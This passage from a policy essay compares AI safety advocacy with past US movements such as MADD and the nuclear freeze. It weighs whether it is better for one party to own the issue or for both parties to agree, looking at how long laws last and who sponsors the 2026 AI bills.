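| Cost of the remedy | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate, then rising | Disputed | Low for tests, high for a pause |
| President's side | Mostly stayed out | For, after hesitating | For | For at first | Against | Against |
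| Passed the test for | About 15 years | Over 20 years | Over 15 years | Over 20 years | Never | Not yet tested |

Having a single demand doesn't explain which movements kept support from both parties. The environmental movement had dozens of demands and kept that support for two decades, while the nuclear freeze movement had one and lost the support of most Republicans in Congress within three years. Opposition from a powerful industry wasn't decisive either, since the Anti-Saloon League beat the brewers and distillers, and car makers couldn't stop the Clean Air Act.

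The president's position fits the pattern better. The freeze was the only movement that a president firmly opposed throughout, and the only one that never won over most of his party in Congress. But presidents also choose sides by looking at who already supports a cause. Reagan came to support raising the drinking age after the House and nearly half the states had acted, so his support may have been partly a result of the movement's success among Republicans.

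Identifiable victims may have mattered as much. A bereaved mother or a man in a wheelchair is hard to dismiss as a partisan, and legislators of either party can meet such people in their own districts. The nuclear freeze movement had no comparable victims because the war it aimed to prevent had not happened.

Five cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. Six present-or-absent features can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The choice of cases matters too. The Equal Rights Amendment for women had sympathetic people and sponsors from both parties, which would seem to be enough to anyone who studied only MADD and the disability movement. The Senate passed it 84–8 in 1972, but Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, then organized a campaign against it. Republicans dropped it from their platform in 1980, and it fell three states short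 of ratification. No president had led the opposition, which is a reason not to overstate the president's role.

All five movements also won their main votes before 1991. Congress then had many conservative Democrats and quite a few liberal Republicans, so a sponsor could find members of the other party who already agreed with him. Bills can still pass by lopsided margins. In 2025 the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-made fakes, posted without the subject's consent. The bill had one narrow demand, young victims told their stories, and the president and his wife supported it. It also required very little of AI developers.

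### How AI safety compares

AI safety's lack of a single demand is its easiest weakness to fix. Some advocates ask for tests, while others ask for outside audits, legal liability or a pause. A movement could ask only for testing and leave the other demands to separate groups.

Finding victims is harder, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened has none. Parents who say that chatbots harmed their children have testified in Congress, and they resemble MADD's founders more than any AI researcher does. They could make legislators willing to regulate AI companies, but a law passed in response to their complaints may cover only children's use of chatbots.

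AI safety's bipartisan support is strongest among voters, since those of both parties favor regulation. Its donors are less evenly split between the parties, whereas the disability movement had Republicans among its leaders and negotiators before lawmakers voted.

The AI industry is rich and concentrated, as the liquor industry was, and it is divided over regulation. AI safety advocates can use the split between Anthropic and its rivals as the Anti-Saloon League used the split between brewers and distillers.

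How much the policy would burden people depends on what the movement demands. Safety tests would cost a few large companies a small part of their revenue. A long pause in AI development would take away products that people hope for or already rely on. Prohibition shows that a movement can win a policy that many voters dislike once they have to live with it.

Trump is an obstacle to bipartisan support for AI safety for now, and Reagan's change of mind on the drinking age isn't a close precedent for a reversal by Trump. Reagan had always agreed that teenagers shouldn't drink and drive, and objected only to the federal government telling the states what to do. Trump has denied the danger itself, which is a harder position to abandon without drawing attention.

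### The closest match

The nuclear freeze is the movement most like AI safety. Both causes concern an unprecedented disaster, depend on technical arguments that experts dispute, and face the objection that a foreign rival would benefit. In both cases, large majorities agreed with the movement's general aim while a Republican president attacked it. The freeze also shows that AI safety could stay popular with the public and still lose most Republicans in Congress. Opposition to data centers has spread through local votes, much as the freeze did, but opposition to dangerous models has not.

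The nuclear freeze is a much better comparison for an AI pause than for a law requiring AI testing. A freeze needed Soviet agreement, and only a president could negotiate it. At least one legislative chamber in each of 23 states endorsed the freeze, but no state could impose it. Private companies build AI, so states can regulate them without federal or Chinese agreement, as long as Congress doesn't block them.

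The drinking-age campaign may be the more useful precedent for a testing law. Reagan complained in 1984 of a "crazy quilt" of state drinking laws, and AI companies now make the same complaint about state AI laws. Congress responded by pushing every state to adopt the strictest drinking age. The preemption the AI industry wants would instead weaken the rules in the strictest states.

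## Whether ownership by one party is worse than agreement among leaders of both

A bill can have supporters in both parties and still not pass. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). People who warn against partisanship usually compare it with cooperation that produces laws, but they should also consider cases where cooperation produces none.

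Ownership here means that one party champions AI safety and the other opposes it. This is stronger than issue ownership in the public's mind, which doesn't require the other party to be hostile. Agreement means that leaders of both parties quietly settle on some rules, and few voters notice. The owning party is assumed to be the Democrats, because they were campaigning on AI in 2026 while a Republican president sided with the industry.

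### The best case for each

A party that owns an issue gives it attention. Party leaders decide what Congress votes on, and a party that had campaigned on AI safety would look weak if it governed for two years without passing anything on it. Its legislators could write a strict bill without satisfying skeptics in the other party, and pass it once their party controlled the government. Until then, the party could pass laws in the states it ran.

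When leaders of both parties agree on rules, neither party gains much by undoing them. Officials would enforce the rules under presidents of either party, and companies would have reason to plan around them instead of waiting for the next election. Agreement can also produce major laws. In 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, majorities that included members of both parties passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that such cooperation now happens most often in response to crises.

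When Solender was writing in September 2026, warnings from employees of AI companies had revived several bipartisan bills, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. Agreement among a few members is of little use if the leaders who control the schedule have no reason to hurry. It may also last only while the measures are weak.

### A simple model

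The comparison can be put roughly like this:

value = chance of enactment × strength of the law × chance it survives

Strength runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is as much protection as any law could provide. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Chance of enactment | Strength | Chance it survives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 20% | 80 | 50% | 8.0 |
| Agreement | 40% | 30 | 90% | 10.8 |

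Agreement comes out slightly ahead. If the chance of enactment under ownership were 27% instead of 20%, the two would be equal. Someone who thinks Democrats are likely to win the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2028 could therefore accept every other number in the table and still prefer ownership.

The formula also gives no value to a law that Congress repeals after four years. This simplification is reasonable for a problem that lasts a century, but many AI safety advocates think the decisive years are close. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call an 18-month delay in one bill "a very, very long wait".

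With so little time, the election calendar matters more than the averages. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto a bill that only Democrats support. Suppose a bipartisan agreement could become law in 2027, and a bill that only Democrats support could become law in late 2029. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could veto any repeal until January 2033, so the Democratic law would be safe for at least three years.

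| Decisive years | Value of ownership | Value of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The next several decades | 20% × 80 × 50% = 8 | 40% × 30 × 90% = 10.8 |
| 2030 to 2032, before a likely repeal | 20% × 80 = 16 | 40% × 30 = 12 |
| 2028, before a one-party law could pass | 0 | 40% × 30 = 12 |

Short timelines therefore favor ownership when the friendly party is about to take power, because a law doesn't have to last long. If that party has to wait, they favor agreement, because a strong law in 2029 can't prevent a disaster in 2028.

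Three things missing from the model could change the ranking again. The first is that half a safeguard may provide much less than half the protection. If a company has to report that its model is dangerous but may release it anyway, the report might prevent nothing, and a law scored at 30 for strength in the model might deserve a 5. That would put ownership by one party well ahead in the first two rows.

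Ownership by one party can also do harm when the other party governs. Suppose Democratic ownership created a 15% chance that Republicans would pass federal preemption and wipe out state protections worth 20 points. The expected loss would be 3 points, which would cut the long-run value of ownership from 8 points to 5.

One outcome can also follow the other. Congress could pass a modest law in 2027, and Democrats could strengthen it in 2029. The first law would give a regulator time to hire staff and learn how to test models. But it might also let legislators say they had already dealt with AI, which would make the second law less likely.

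### How often Congress needs both parties

Research on Congress suggests that one-party laws are rare, so the 20% figure for ownership may be too high. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee listed 254 priorities of majority parties in Congress between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing it wanted on 49%, some of what it wanted on about 31%, and most of what it wanted on 20%.

On just 10 of the 254, the majority got most of what it wanted even though most of the other party voted against it in both chambers and none of that party's top leaders endorsed it. Nine of the 10 became law when a single party held the House, the Senate and the presidency. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* notes that control of the three has been divided for about three-quarters of the time since 1980.

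In a Niskanen Center article about their book *The Limits of Party*, Curry and Lee also argue that parties are now too cohesive for a majority to pass laws by winning over a handful of moderates, so legislation tends to pass with large majorities from both parties or not at all. If they are right, Democrats with 56 senators may not be able to pass an AI law by persuading just four Republicans. They may need Republican leaders to let their members vote for it, and could get 20 Republican votes or none depending on what those leaders decide.

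The 10 in 254 figure doesn't measure the chance that a partisan AI bill would pass, because many of the other 244 were priorities that the majority pursued with the other party's help or that its own members couldn't agree on. The data also stop in 2016, and single parties passed very large laws in 2017, 2021, 2022 and 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

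Reconciliation would be hard to use for AI safety. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose, which would probably rule out a requirement to test models. Republicans had a similar problem in 2025 with their moratorium on state AI laws. They tried to solve it by tying the moratorium to federal funds, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

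Democrats could instead change the Senate's rules so that any bill could pass with 51 votes. If their party owned the issue, this would make an AI safety law more likely to pass but less likely to survive, because Republicans could later repeal it with 51 votes too.

### How long laws last

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. It found that a Congress was most likely to restructure, cut or end a program created by a Congress with a substantially different partisan makeup.

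In a program's first ten years, Congress has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing or ending it, and a 1% chance of ending it outright, according to figures in an interview published by the Niskanen Center. Programs that last beyond the first decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

At 4.5% a year, about 37% of programs would change or end within ten years, but only 13% within three. So if the decisive period for AI lasts only a few years, even an ordinary program would probably outlast it.

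LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a study of major repeals between 1877 and 2012, in which partisan factors also had the largest effect. Repeal became more likely after elections removed the coalition that had passed the law, and tax laws were among the most vulnerable.

Neither study shows that a law with votes from both parties outlasts a party-line law. Berry and colleagues compared the makeup of Congresses, so they would treat a nearly unanimous program and a bitterly contested one from the same year alike. Federal domestic programs also mostly provide money or services, so they have recipients who can defend them. A rule on testing AI models would have fewer obvious defenders.

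The Senate's 60-vote requirement protects a regulatory law after it passes. If some Republicans helped pass an AI law in 2027 and their party later turned against it, a Republican majority would normally need 60 votes to repeal it. A hostile president could still greatly weaken the law by appointing a regulator who never blocked a model or by understaffing the testing agency.

### What happened to one party's policies

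Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010 without a single Republican vote. Republicans campaigned against it for seven years, then won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In July 2017 the Senate rejected their last serious attempt at repeal by 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting against it. Republicans later removed the tax penalty for going without insurance and cut back other parts, but most of the law survived.

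By 2017, millions of people had insurance because of the Affordable Care Act and knew what they would lose if it were repealed. Democrats had also held 60 Senate seats when they passed the main bill, so they could write a broad law with its own rules for insurers, which was much harder to take apart than a budget measure.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 did worse. It passed the Senate 51 to 50 through reconciliation, with no Republican votes, and offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy, much of it in tax credits. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut it back, winning the Senate vote by the same margin. They ended the credit for new electric cars within three months and put early deadlines on the credits for wind and solar farms, but kept much of the support for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries.

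The Inflation Reduction Act had beneficiaries too, and much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect the energy credits, but only two voted against the final bill, which cut many of them, perhaps because companies that might have built factories are a weaker constituency than patients already getting treatment. Still, the law had been in force for almost three years, during which companies built plants and people bought electric cars. Lasting that long would count as a success if the three years were the decisive ones for the problem a law addressed.

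An AI safety law would resemble the clean-energy credits more than health insurance. If it worked, the people whose lives it saved wouldn't know it had saved them. Its defenders would more likely be the firms that audit AI models, and perhaps developers who had already paid to comply and didn't want less careful rivals to catch up.

Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. It made developers of the largest models report the results of safety tests, but a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. Critics within AI safety argue that advocates lost Republican goodwill for a small gain. Defenders reply that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that the order made it normal for governments to ask about safety testing.

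Trump's later actions complicate this lesson. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the administration's approach as "de facto" licensing of AI models. That approach goes further than Biden's order did.

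So Republican hostility to an AI policy can be strong enough to end it and still not last. Trump may have objected to Biden more than to safety tests, or the hostility may have faded because AI had become much more capable and officials were more worried by 2026. Either way, the 16 months between the revocation and Trump's own order would have been a serious loss if they had fallen in the decisive period.

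Trump's system is also as easy to undo as Biden's order was. The next president could drop it without a vote in Congress, and voters might not notice. Conner notes that the administration hadn't published the framework behind the system, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered.

### What happened to agreements

Agreement between leaders of both parties can produce strong policy, as it did with American controls on chip exports to China. Trump restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in his first term. In October 2022 Biden's administration went much further and barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Trump kept most of these controls when he returned to office, although they cost Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, billions of dollars in sales.

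No mass movement pushed for export controls. Officials and legislators in both parties worried about Chinese military power, and most voters never heard of the rules. This is close to what insiders hope for in AI safety. But the controls hurt a foreign rival as well as an American company, and both parties could present them as a way to win a race. It would be harder to win support for a rule that slowed American developers.

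The agreement was also less firm than it looked. In 2025 Trump blocked sales to China of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. That December he said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Members of both parties objected, but the executive branch had made the controls and could loosen them unless Congress wrote them into law. In December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about the alleged diversion of its chips to China, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

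Britain wrote its cross-party agreement into law in 2008, when the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The act required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, with legal limits for each five-year period and an independent committee to check progress. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero. British emissions have fallen by about half since 1990, although much of that came from replacing coal and some would have happened without the act.

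In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the UK's Climate Change Act. They had lost the 2024 election badly and were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that opposes net zero. The cross-party agreement had lasted 17 years, including 14 under Conservative-led governments, which is a long time given how fast AI changes. But a nearly unanimous vote in 2008 did not stop the party's leaders from changing sides when their electoral interests changed.

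The British agreement also followed public pressure. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had campaigned for the law since 2005 under the name "The Big Ask". Nearly 200,000 people contacted their members of parliament, and most members signed a motion in favor. David Cameron, who wanted to modernize the Conservatives, then pressed the Labour government to go faster. Leaders of both parties can therefore agree under public pressure, at least when the parties are competing for the same voters. This precedent is more useful to advocates of a mass base than either outcome in the model.

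### Who sponsors AI bills

In December 2026, AI safety in Congress was neither clearly owned by one party nor clearly agreed on by the leaders of both. The table lists the lead sponsors of the main bills. The details of the original FRONTIER Act come from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and most of the other details come from Hashim and colleagues and from Solender.

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Main measure |
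|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin | Published safety plans and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | None formally | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | None | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy | Binding standards and government evaluators inside companies |
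| AI evaluation bill | Blumenthal | Hawley | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu | Moran | A way for people to shut down AI systems |

Agreement between the parties does not always mean a weak bill. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, they judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the government block a model, hold developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others, and limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.

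Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should show they had "done their homework" before wide release, and that the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Those are conservative reasons to support a demanding bill. But one Republican's signature on a draft is weak evidence of how the rest would vote. The bill may also look tougher than it would be in the years that matter, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

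The FRONTIER Act moved the other way. Its July version had three sponsors from each party. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic sponsor Scott Peters presented the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to separate rules in fifty states. After the midterms, Lori Trahan released a revised version that left stronger state laws in place. Obernolte was still talking to her but had not signed on. Preemption of state laws seems to be one of his conditions for supporting the bill, and Democrats had less reason to accept it after winning both chambers.

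Adam Schiff's bills fit the usual expectation better. His MONITOR Act, which would require government approval of new models, has no Republican sponsor. But *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) announced a narrower bill, introduced with two Republicans, that would help companies and researchers share information about security threats, such as foreign rivals copying American models.

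Oddly, the MONITOR Act would, in the view of Hashim and colleagues, largely write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The parties are also closer on outside audits. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies in the accord have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

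Leaders of both parties therefore accept that someone outside an AI company should check its models, but they disagree about whether the law should force the company to allow this. The disagreement is serious because the accord has no penalties, but it is narrower than the dispute over whether climate change was real.

Democrats have sponsored the main state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Scott Wiener wrote California's, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's, both in 2025. In 2026, Illinois Republicans joined Democrats in almost unanimously passing a bill sponsored by Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat. Levy notes that it built on the California and New York laws. In Utah, which Republicans control, a bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia stalled after the White House opposed it.

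Democratic support doesn't guarantee a law's survival either. Colorado, where Republicans weren't in power, passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then weakened it in May 2026 under pressure from its Democratic governor, Jared Polis. A law that worries employers and technology companies can lose support within the party that passed it.

### Requiring sponsors from both parties

Some AI safety advocates propose endorsing a bill only if it has co-sponsors from both parties. An executive order can't have co-sponsors, so this rule would have kept them from promoting Biden's. The rule would also help them spot weak Republican support early, because if no Republican will co-sponsor a bill before it becomes controversial, four are unlikely to vote for it afterwards.

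Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), found that members of Congress who attract more co-sponsors from the other party get more of their bills through, whether or not their own party is in the majority. This may be partly because uncontroversial bills attract both co-sponsors and votes. In that case, a rule of seeking support from both parties would push advocates toward measures that hardly anyone opposes, such as information sharing.

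As a strict condition, the rule would have odd results. Advocates could have endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July but would have had to abandon it in November, when Obernolte's name was removed and protection for state laws was added. The rule would also let party leaders easily block endorsements. If Trump told Republicans not to sign any AI bill, advocates would have to stop endorsing bills, even if several Republicans were privately willing to vote for one.

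The rule also measures the wrong thing. A federal bill needs either 60 senators and the president's signature, or 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, the second route requires 11 Republicans. One co-sponsor with no influence over the other Republicans would hardly help, while a committee chair who declines to sign but promises a hearing might help a lot.

It makes more sense as a default that advocates can drop when they have a reason to. If a federal bill has to pass before 2029, they should look for Republican sponsors while they are still drafting it and find out what those Republicans would want in return. Leaving room for state laws, as Maloy wanted, is a concession that makes a bill stronger, but preempting them could leave people less protected than they would be with no federal law.

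In a state where one party has a large majority, waiting for a co-sponsor from the other party could delay a law that would pass anyway. Advocates could instead seek votes from the smaller party, as happened in Illinois. A Republican who voted for an Illinois law would find it harder to call the same rules a Democratic plot when Congress considers them.
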